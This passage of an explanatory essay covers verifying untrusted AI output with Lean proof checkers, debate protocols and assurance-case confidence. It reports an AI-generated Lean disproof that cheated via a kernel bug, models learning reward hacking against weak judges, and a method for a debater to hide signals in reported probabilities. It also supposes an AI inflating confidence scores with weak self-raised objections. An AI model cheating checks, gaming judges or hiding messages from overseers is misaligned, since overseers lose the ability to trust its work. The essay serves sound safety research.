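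Breitner thinks the real solution is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly to make such a proof possible, and proved parts of the kernel correct. According to a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reprinted in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), Breitner's own checker, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The proof assumes set theory, so it also addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might be flawed. People still have to trust the check of that proof and the computer that runs con-leche, but a checker with such a proof is a much stronger defence than another kernel without one.

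### A bet on whether experts would notice

After the Collatz episode, a formal-methods researcher and a Lean metaprogrammer (someone who writes programs that extend Lean) bet $256 on whether a flawed proof could fool experts. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a supposedly significant result that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined the proof. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

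The researcher's main argument is that models trained by reinforcement learning have often learned to cheat, and that there is no reason why Lean should be an exception. Lean is very attractive for this kind of training, in which a model earns rewards for accepted answers, because it checks every proof automatically. Reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the Collatz disproof was cheating, but the researcher expects stronger models to hide their cheating better. The researcher is also pessimistic because of a background in computer security, where attackers keep finding methods that defenders had not considered.

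The metaprogrammer also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot them. Any proof that exploits a kernel bug has to go through the exported file, which cannot run code and which experts can examine with as many tools as they like. A trick that gets past the kernel often fails elsewhere. For example, Lean's ordinary front end rejects the faulty part of the Collatz disproof when it is written as normal source code. Programs that interfere with Lean also tend to use distinctive commands, which a text search can find. The metaprogrammer worries more about size, because an AI can hide a small trick in a hundred million lines.

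The metaprogrammer has the better case on kernel bugs, especially if reviewers use con-leche as well as Comparator. The researcher's best chance is a subtly wrong statement, and the metaprogrammer admits having said little about that risk. Both want AI companies to be careful when training models on Lean. A model that had learned to fool both the kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool many people too.

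By early December 2026 no known proof had met the terms of the bet. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. The invalid DeepSeek proofs may be a partial exception, though they do not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. The most prominent AI-written proof since the bet was of the Riemann Hypothesis, and it was correct.

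### Standards for unsolved problems

Lean's users had been preparing for such a proof. In December 2025 Rute warned that they had no clear notion of what makes a proof from a crank or an AI system correct, and no guidance on how to verify an important theorem. He asked for better documentation, more testing of Comparator, and trusted files that state well-known open problems using only Mathlib. He did not rule out extra axioms entirely, but thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust.

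Joseph Myers replied that Mathlib would first need more definitions. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, relied on over 4,000 lines of definitions and other material that Mathlib lacked. Kevin Buzzard doubted that guidance would help with cranks, because he expected them to believe their chatbots instead of reading it. Timothy Chow suggested deciding first what kind of adversary a check should withstand, since defending against a government with almost unlimited resources is different from defending against an AI that is only good at finding bugs.

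On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it had 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it met four criteria from a blog post published eight days before the release:

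- The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
- The code proves that statement. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed the match.
- The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche and several independent checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out altered definitions in those files. Nanoda checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. This would be a weakness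 if nobody else had checked, but other people compiled the code and ran the checkers themselves.

The Riemann Hypothesis was unusually easy to check in one respect, because experts had agreed on its formal statement before anyone had a proof. Chow had pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to check, because a referee must first confirm that the Lean theorem matches the lemma as written in the paper. Most claims from an untrusted AI, including the one about the reservoir, are more like such a lemma.

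## Settling the remaining steps by debate

Suppose a kernel has accepted every proof in the argument about the reservoir. The operator still has to decide whether the model covers the river's real inflows, whether the sensor is accurate enough and what counts as overtopping. Even one of these questions can require a lot of judgement. Forty years of hourly river records contain about 350,000 readings, and some of the highest may come from a stuck float rather than a flood. An AI can sort through all of them and report that no real flood exceeded the limit *Q*, but the operator cannot repeat that work to check the report. Debate is a way to settle the question by asking people about only a few readings.

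### A computation that asks for judgements

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the most exact account of how this could work. It treats an argument as a long computation. Most of the steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers, and a machine can check any one of them. At some steps, the computation asks an oracle a question and gets an answer without an explanation. The oracle represents human judgement or another outside source, such as a sensor. In the river records, the oracle decides whether a reading looks faulty, and the rest is arithmetic. An argument that combines Lean proofs with steps that rely on judgement has the same form.

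Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how a weak checker can verify the work of a single untrusted machine. But those methods need an exact description of the whole computation, and nobody can write human judgement as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by having two AI systems compete. The 2018 version of debate also did this, but its honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computing power. In the new version, the honest debater does little more work than it takes to carry out the argument, and the judge does far less.

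If people always answered a question in the same way, the protocol would be simple. Alice would write out every step of the argument, Bob would name one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge would check only that step. An argument for a wrong conclusion must contain a bad step, so an honest Bob could always name one. If the argument were correct, a dishonest Bob would have no bad step to name.

### The protocol, move by move

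Real people disagree, so the full protocol treats each judgement as a probability. Alice claims that the computation answers yes with a probability of at least two-thirds, and Bob disputes this. Each round covers one step:

1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as yes, given the earlier steps. For a mechanical step this is 0 or 1. For a judged step, it is the share of people she expects to say yes.
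2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is random if either number is, so neither debater can steer it alone.
3. If the random number is no higher than Alice's probability, the step comes out as yes. Otherwise it comes out as no. Later steps build on this outcome.
4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate.

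If Bob stops the debate, the judge looks only at the disputed step. If the step is mechanical, the judge runs it. If it is a judged step, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if her figure is close enough to their answers. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher gives the AI a plan: find the studies, drop any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what remains with a standard statistical model. The statistics are mechanical, but whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. Bob objects, and the question goes to human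 raters. Alice wins if about 75% of them call the study clearly flawed. Bob wins if only 40% do, or if 95% do, because Alice has to predict the share of people who will agree, not just the majority's answer.

Alice can also devise the plan herself. The computation then begins by checking every step of the plan and its justification, and Bob can object to any of those checks.

### The theorem and its price

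A poll of raters can't measure a percentage exactly, so a dishonest Alice can misstate each probability slightly and still win any challenge. Over thousands of steps, these small errors could add up to a wrong conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the computation is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount.

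The value of *K* depends on how the argument uses the judgements. Suppose that 30 of the river's readings are above *Q*, and the AI says that all 30 are faulty. Its conclusion holds only if all 30 judgements come out as yes. If each has a 99.9% chance of yes, the chance that all 30 do is 97%. If each has a 99% chance, it is only 74%. Lowering each probability by 0.9 percentage points lowers the overall probability by 23 points, so *K* is at least 25. Suppose instead that an argument relies on the majority of 1,000 judgements, each with a two-thirds chance of yes. All the probabilities would have to fall by about 17 points before the majority was likely to change, and *K* is only about 5.

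For a *K*-Lipschitz computation of *T* steps that itself gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that:

- if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever Bob does;
- if the claim is false, an honest Bob holds Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5, whatever Alice does;
- the honest debater's work grows no faster than *K*²*T* log *T*, the judge's no faster than *K*² + *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question, and the number of human judgements no faster than *K*².

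These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate improves on the success rate of 3/5, and the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time. More importantly, the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*, so an argument a thousand times longer would need no more of them if *K* stayed the same.

With the constants in the paper, even *K* = 1 allows Alice an error of only one part in 600, and settling a single objection still takes about 20 million human answers. The theorem is useful for showing how this number grows, but a practical version would need a test that requires far fewer answers.

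The protocol is mainly a way to train models. During training, the debaters predict human judgements from what they have already learned, and only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, no people take part. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so the check relies heavily on Bob, who is also an untrusted AI.

The theorem has other demanding conditions. Both debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. Alice must also be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check given enough time, so she can't use a reliable hunch that she can't spell out. The theorem also defines the right answer as the one that human judgements lead to, so if most hydrologists share a mistaken belief about the river, an honest debate will reach the mistaken conclusion.

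### The proof in Lean

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean. According to the documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers the protocol's correctness and how many questions each participant asks the oracle, but not memory use or any other running time. The Lean version assumes a trusted source of random numbers, whereas in the paper the debaters generate them together. Its Lipschitz condition is also slightly easier to meet, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

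Irving (2023) announced the proof to other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". He gave the protocol's completeness and soundness as 3/5 each, both probabilities of success. The paper gives soundness as 2/5 because it uses the probability that a false claim is accepted, while the Lean version uses the probability that it is rejected.

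The proof is about ideal players, so it is not evidence that training will produce debaters who play this way, or that people judge caffeine studies well.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. The debaters would have much less to do if they expanded only the part of the argument they disagree about, as in the prime-counting example, where about ten halvings were enough. But that works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the flaw.

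Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Alice dishonestly claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number *X* and argues that no factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime. But he would have to find a factor to say which half of her argument is false.

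Alice does not need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano explain how a debater can build such an argument for any answer. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and argues that the subclaim supports the answer. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way, repeating the process for many rounds. The resulting argument either rests on something true or includes so many substantial false claims that it can easily support a false answer.

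A judge can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano give as examples, less than half of the argument contained around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest Bob can also attack a sound argument by insisting that it contains a mistake he can't find, which is what an honest Bob says about an obfuscated argument.

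Machine checking defeats many of these arguments. Suppose Alice must give a Lean proof of every step that has a formal statement. For RSA-2048, she would need to prove that no factor lies below *X* and that none lies above it. At least one of these statements is false, and a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, so Bob does not have to know which one it is. The kernel also rejects invalid joining steps. Alice might respond by moving the flaw into the translation into Lean, and a debate about the formal statement would then have to expose it.

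She could also move it into the judged steps, where the kernel can't help. For example, a geologist might divide the reservoir's steep banks into 200 stretches, because a landslide could push a wave over the dam. Alice claims that no stretch will slide in a great storm. Both debaters know from similar valleys that about one stretch in 200 does slide, but neither knows which one will slide here. Lean can confirm that there will be no landslide if all 200 stretches hold, but that inference isn't in dispute. If the judge examines one stretch at random, the chance of choosing the bad one is 1 in 200.

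### Putting odds on every subclaim

The judge could answer Alice by multiplying probabilities. If each of the 200 stretches has a 99.5% chance of holding and the risks are independent, the chance that they all hold is only 37%, and nobody has to identify the weak one. Prover-estimator debate builds on this idea. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which first appeared in 2025.

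Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim small enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points if Bob's figure turns out to be wrong in the direction she named, either because it conflicts with his later figures or because the person disagrees with it. She loses points if it is wrong in the other direction.

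Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among *q* and does not know which it is. Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. The one she picks will almost certainly be true, so his estimate is off by only 1/*q* and she gains very little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to at most 1/*q*². Bob wins without finding the flaw because Alice cannot show that his doubts are unreasonable.

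But Bob could treat a true claim the same way, by doubting everything slightly. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so *ρ* is 4. For the river banks, *ρ* is 200. If exactly one stretch is bad and every stretch is equally likely to be the bad one, each subclaim has only a 0.5% chance of being false, but the conclusion is certainly false.

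Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. Stability matters only when the claim is true, because an honest Alice may lose if every argument she can find for it is unstable. When checking an untrusted AI, it is better to miss a true conclusion in this way than to accept a false one.

The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few pieces at a time. The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions, so an individual debate can still go wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed a mistake in the original theorem's definition of stability before joining the paper as authors.

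Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a mathematical proof is very unstable, because one bad step ruins it, while a conclusion from many pieces of noisy evidence is often stable. They suggest that a future protocol might therefore require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the others. They call it an optimistic hope that every relevant problem belongs to one of these two groups. The argument about the river banks belongs to neither, because it is as fragile as a proof but no kernel can check it.

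### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one. A person judges the final subclaim.

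A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would change her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>* of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. He uses the weights with the smallest total, *ρ*, and picks subclaim *i* with probability *t<sub>i</sub>*/*ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

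Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and the claim stands if a majority do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of the 66 at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would overturn the majority. Bob would then have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and under a sensible limit on *ρ* Alice would lose immediately.

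In a tree with *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ<sup>d</sup>*. For example, if *ρ* = 4 and every claim has 99 subclaims, a tree with three levels has nearly a million claims at the bottom, but Bob's chance of catching a false claim is at least 1 in 64, and about 290 debates raise it to 99%. The guarantee holds for each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training easier, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's.

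Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgements and has no information about how people make them. Finding a flaw takes on the order of *ρ<sup>d</sup>* judgements, including those that Bob works out for himself. If a chain has *T* steps that must all hold, Alice can keep halving it, so *ρ* is 2 and there are log₂ *T* levels. Finding a flaw then takes on the order of *T* judgements, so Bob might as well check every step. This matters a lot for judged steps but hardly at all for deductive ones, because a kernel can check those without any human judgement.

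The practical remedy is to build arguments that still hold if a judgement is wrong. A safety argument that needs all three sensors to be accurate has a *ρ* of 3, while one that needs any two of the three, as with the median in the emergency brake, has a *ρ* of 1.5. Where the operator cannot add such redundancy, people may have to judge every item, which is feasible for 30 suspicious readings but much slower for 200 stretches of bank.

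### Reading less, and doing without an opponent

A judge can also settle a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows this for an answer that a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. For a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it counts only the bits the judge reads, not the time needed to determine them. A geologist may need a week to decide whether a river bank is safe, even though the answer is a single bit.

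Other researchers also remove the second debater, as Guan and colleagues do with rewinding. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a person can efficiently check a single untrusted AI in two settings. In the first, which rewinding also needs, a few wrong judgements do not change the result. In the second, the oracle has a special algebraic form, which we have no reason to expect of human judgement. The first setting is more promising but excludes fragile arguments. Li and colleagues show that any computation robust enough for this setting also has limited sensitivity, so debate handles such computations well too.

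Zhang and colleagues also use one AI, but they allow for mistakes by the person who checks its work. In their example, an organizer tests a conference schedule by choosing one of its requirements at random and checking it against the records. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, 30 such checks would miss the problem 21% of the time. But if the organizer wrongly fails 2% of the requirements that are met, a schedule that meets them all would pass 30 checks only 55% of the time. Adding checks makes both good and bad schedules less likely to pass. A proof assistant could do some checks exactly, which would remove human error from those steps.

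### Honest debaters with other aims

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, so an AI that says only true things can still choose among them to serve a hidden aim. For instance, it could win a debate about the reservoir with true examples that all make one contractor look careless.

Holland and colleagues describe how Alice could pass on hidden information in doubly-efficient debate. Her probabilities only have to be close to the true ones, so she could send a signal by choosing whether to report 75.01% or 74.99%. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without much effect on her chance of winning. As a partial remedy, they add a test for errors that persist over many rounds. The test gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy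 they studied.

### How well judges do

The theorems take human judgement as the standard of truth, but people are often wrong about hard questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. They designed the experiments so that about half the judges began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several judges gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

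This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes. But the judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%, and a judge who is right 58% of the time is a weak safeguard. Judging should be easier in the theoretical protocols, where people assess one small step instead of a whole debate.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels, which is a reason to use judges from several model families.

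Some of debate's reported advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Elasky and colleagues point out that a single adviser can look weaker than it is if the experimenters make it defend an answer it would not endorse. In earlier trials, the gains from debate were clearest when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and were smaller and less consistent otherwise.

Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6%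 without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. In early runs, however, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think judge-hacking is probably the default outcome. They could detect it here because the problems had known answers.

Many judged steps have no known correct answer to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.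 Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might well have improved the judgements of both. The models judged without a debate, but the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs. Agreement was 53% before these discussions, and 68% afterwards for the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about.

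### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have let debaters call a proof checker. Such a trial would test the hybrid that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, and researchers already have most of what they need to run it.

Researchers could start with short safety arguments for small programs. Some steps would be proofs that a program meets its specification, and others would be claims that the specification suits a described situation. The researchers would know which arguments were sound, but the judges would not. The unsound ones would contain a false lemma, a formal statement that does not match its description, or a false claim about the situation. Some of these should be obfuscated, with a single bad judgement among dozens of good ones.

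Judges would see these arguments from one AI or from two opposing AIs, with or without Lean. Comparing the four combinations would show how much the opponent and Lean each help. The researchers should measure the judges' accuracy on each kind of error, the time they spend, and how often they reject a sound argument.

Lean should stop nearly all the false lemmas, but its effect on the other errors is hard to predict. Judges might use the time they save to examine the premises more carefully, or seeing check marks beside the proved steps might make them trust the rest too much. If the researchers also trained the debaters, they could find out whether dishonest debaters learn to put their errors in the premises instead of the proofs.

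## How much confidence the whole argument earns

Even after a kernel has accepted the proofs about the reservoir and judges have accepted the other steps, the operator cannot be certain of any of them. The operator wants to know how likely the argument is to be wrong somewhere and which step deserves more money and time.

### Adding up the doubts

If the steps together imply the claim, the claim can be false only if at least one step is false. The chance of that is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

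P(claim is false) ≤ P(step 1 is false) + … + P(step *n* is false).

This is the union bound, and it holds however the steps are related. It gives the exact chance that some step is false when no two steps can be false together, and otherwise overstates it. If the steps are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others, the product rule gives the exact figure:

P(every step is true) = P(step 1 is true) × … × P(step *n* is true).

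Here are some invented doubts for the reservoir.

| What might be wrong | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The model misses inflows that the real river will bring | 2% |
| The formal statement does not mean what the operator means | 1% |
| The sensor's error exceeds its assumed bound | 0.5% |
| One of the two proofs is invalid | 0.01% |
| **Union bound on the total** | **3.51%** |

If the steps fail independently, the total doubt is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9999), or 3.47%. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same total, 3.51%, because two steps are very unlikely to both fail. If the steps tend to fail together, the total could be as low as 2%, the largest single doubt, but it can't be higher than 3.51%.

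Better proofs would barely reduce the total doubt. If more kernels cut the doubt about the proofs to a tenth, the total would fall from 3.51% to 3.501%. Halving the doubt about the model would bring it down to 2.51%, so the operator should hire another hydrologist before running another proof checker. The proofs are still worth having, because if an engineer had read the code instead and remained 10% unsure that it keeps the water down, the total would be 13.5%.

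The table also leaves out the assumptions about the gate, the computer and the reservoir's dimensions. If each of the three has a doubt of 0.5%, the total rises to 5.01%. Including them makes the argument more complete but its score worse, so an AI rewarded for a low total could learn to leave steps out.

Doubts also add up quickly in arguments about AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. This small fragment of a safety case has seven components that need a probability. With illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main pieces of evidence, the product rule gives 20% confidence and the union bound gives none. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.3%, which the paper describes as extremely difficult.

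The guaranteed safe AI proposal's bound for a plan of *n* steps, (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, is a product of the same kind, with ε as the chance of a modelling error at each step. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.905, compared with 0.9 from the union bound. The product holds without full independence if the chance of an error at each step, given that the model was right at all the earlier ones, is at most ε.

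Applied to the reservoir hour by hour, with ε = 0.001 and 8,760 hours in the year, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only about 0.02%. Keeping the doubt for the whole year at 2% would require an error rate of about two in a million per hour, and no river record could establish a rate that low. But a model's errors tend to persist. A spillway that is blocked at noon will probably still be blocked at one o'clock, so the year contains far fewer than 8,760 separate chances of error. It makes more sense to estimate the doubt about the model once, for the whole year.

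### Reviewers who share a mistake

Dependence between reviewers matters a great deal when several of them check the same step, even though dependence between steps made little difference to the total for the reservoir.

Suppose that 17% of models like the reservoir's have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer always approves a sound model but misses a flaw 10% of the time. One approval then lowers the doubt about the model from 17% to the 2% in the table. If three reviewers work independently, all three will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of flaws. Three approvals would reduce the doubt about the model to 0.02% and the total for the whole argument to 1.53%.

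Now suppose that all three reviewers learned hydrology from the same textbook, or are copies of one AI, and that they all believe great storms always arrive at least a day apart. If this belief accounts for half of each reviewer's misses, the chance that all three miss a flaw is about 5%, which is 50 times what the product rule gave. The doubt about the model is then about 1%, and the total is 2.53%.

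More reviewers of the same kind would not help. If *c* is the share of flaws that everyone misses, and *m* is the chance that a reviewer misses any other flaw, the chance that *k* reviewers all miss a flaw is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m<sup>k</sup>*.

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. With a hundred of them, the doubt about the model would still be about 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 includes a measure that takes account of this. If a first piece of evidence *E*<sub>1</sub> already supports a claim *C*, then a second piece, *E*<sub>2</sub>, multiplies the confidence in *C* by

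P(*E*<sub>2</sub> | *C* and *E*<sub>1</sub>) / P(*E*<sub>2</sub> | *E*<sub>1</sub>).

The second piece of evidence therefore adds most when, even after the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false. A reviewer who thinks like the previous one would probably approve a false claim that the previous one had approved. Mud that ancient floods left high on the river's banks would be a better check on the model, because it could show that the textbook is wrong.

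The doubts themselves can have the same problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests taking probabilities from a panel of language models instead of human experts, partly because others can then reproduce the result. Reproducibility is an advantage, but if the panel consists of copies of one model, others will also reproduce that model's mistakes.

### Accidents that the model allows

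The reservoir's theorem is that the water never reaches the crest in the model. Many safety claims are weaker and include a probability. A weaker theorem might be that, in the model, the chance of overtopping is at most 1 in 10,000 a year. The 3.51% is separate from that chance, and measures how much the operator should doubt that the theorem applies to this dam at all.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the difference with a weather forecaster. If forecasts like "It will be sunny tomorrow" turn out wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can have 95% confidence in that forecast. A forecast of a 70% chance of sun would also need its own measure of confidence.

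To combine the two figures, the operator needs a third, the chance *q* of overtopping in a year if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then at most about

0.965 × 0.0001 + 0.0351 × *q*.

If *q* is 1%, this comes to about 1 in 2,200. A much stronger theorem, with a limit of one in a million, would reduce it only to about 1 in 2,800, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the argument. If the operator knows nothing about *q* and must assume the worst, the figure is 3.5% with either theorem.

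The two kinds of uncertainty also behave differently when people use an argument many times. Suppose a hundred dams rely on the same model. If the model is right, floods will overtop perhaps one of them in a century, but if it is wrong, all hundred are less safe every year than their operators think.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as justifying a claim that harmful failures will be rare, for example no more than one in a million demands on the system. For the most critical systems, the usual limit is below one in a billion. A 3.5% doubt about the argument is far larger than either figure. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, and prefer to surround an AI component with simpler systems that people can verify by conventional means. This reduces *q*, since those systems may still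 prevent an accident when the argument about the AI is wrong.

An author can also choose whether to put the uncertainty in the claim or in the confidence assigned to it. "The dam will not overtop" is a strong claim that deserves less confidence, while "the dam will overtop at most once in 10,000 years" is a weaker claim that may deserve more. A reader needs to see the claim and the confidence, because one number can't convey both.

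### Defeaters

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examine an assurance case from four perspectives: whether its logic is sound, what probability it supports, how well it withstands challenge, and what risks remain. They calculate probabilities only for cases they have already judged sound. Their goal is an "indefeasible" case, one with no unresolved credible doubts that could change the decision.

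They call such a doubt a defeater. Defeaters are usually classified into three kinds, all of which can apply to the claim that the reservoir's inflows will stay within *Q*.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | A parish record describes a flood far larger than *Q* |
| Undermining | The evidence | The river gauge stuck during the three worst storms |
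| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | The records are accurate, but the climate has since changed |

An open defeater makes the claim it attacks "unsupported", along with every claim above it, including the top-level one. If someone asks about fallen trees in the spillway and nobody has an answer, the operator has no case yet, rather than a case with 96% confidence. The author can answer the doubt, change the system, or explicitly accept what is left as a residual risk.

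This is a better rule than simple arithmetic for an argument that comes from an untrusted AI. The union bound would let the AI assign the trees a doubt of 0.1% and carry on, whereas Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to investigate them first. But people can still accept a residual risk too easily, and for new kinds of harm they may have no way of estimating it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a case where the reasoning is circular. A company relies on monitoring to catch cyberattacks that nobody has imagined, because nobody can test for them. Someone then doubts the monitoring, and assessing that doubt means estimating the harm from those same attacks.

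The search for defeaters resembles a debate in which the developers argue that the system is safe and other people try to show that they are wrong. The paper cites an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile-defence system. One of the reviewers said they found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

It is unclear how much confidence an answered defeater should add. On one view, answering it only restores the confidence the case had before anyone raised the doubt. On another, the case should end up with more confidence than before because it withstood a challenge. Some methods score a case by the fraction of raised defeaters that have been answered. An untrusted AI could easily inflate that score by raising a hundred weak objections to its own argument and answering all of them.

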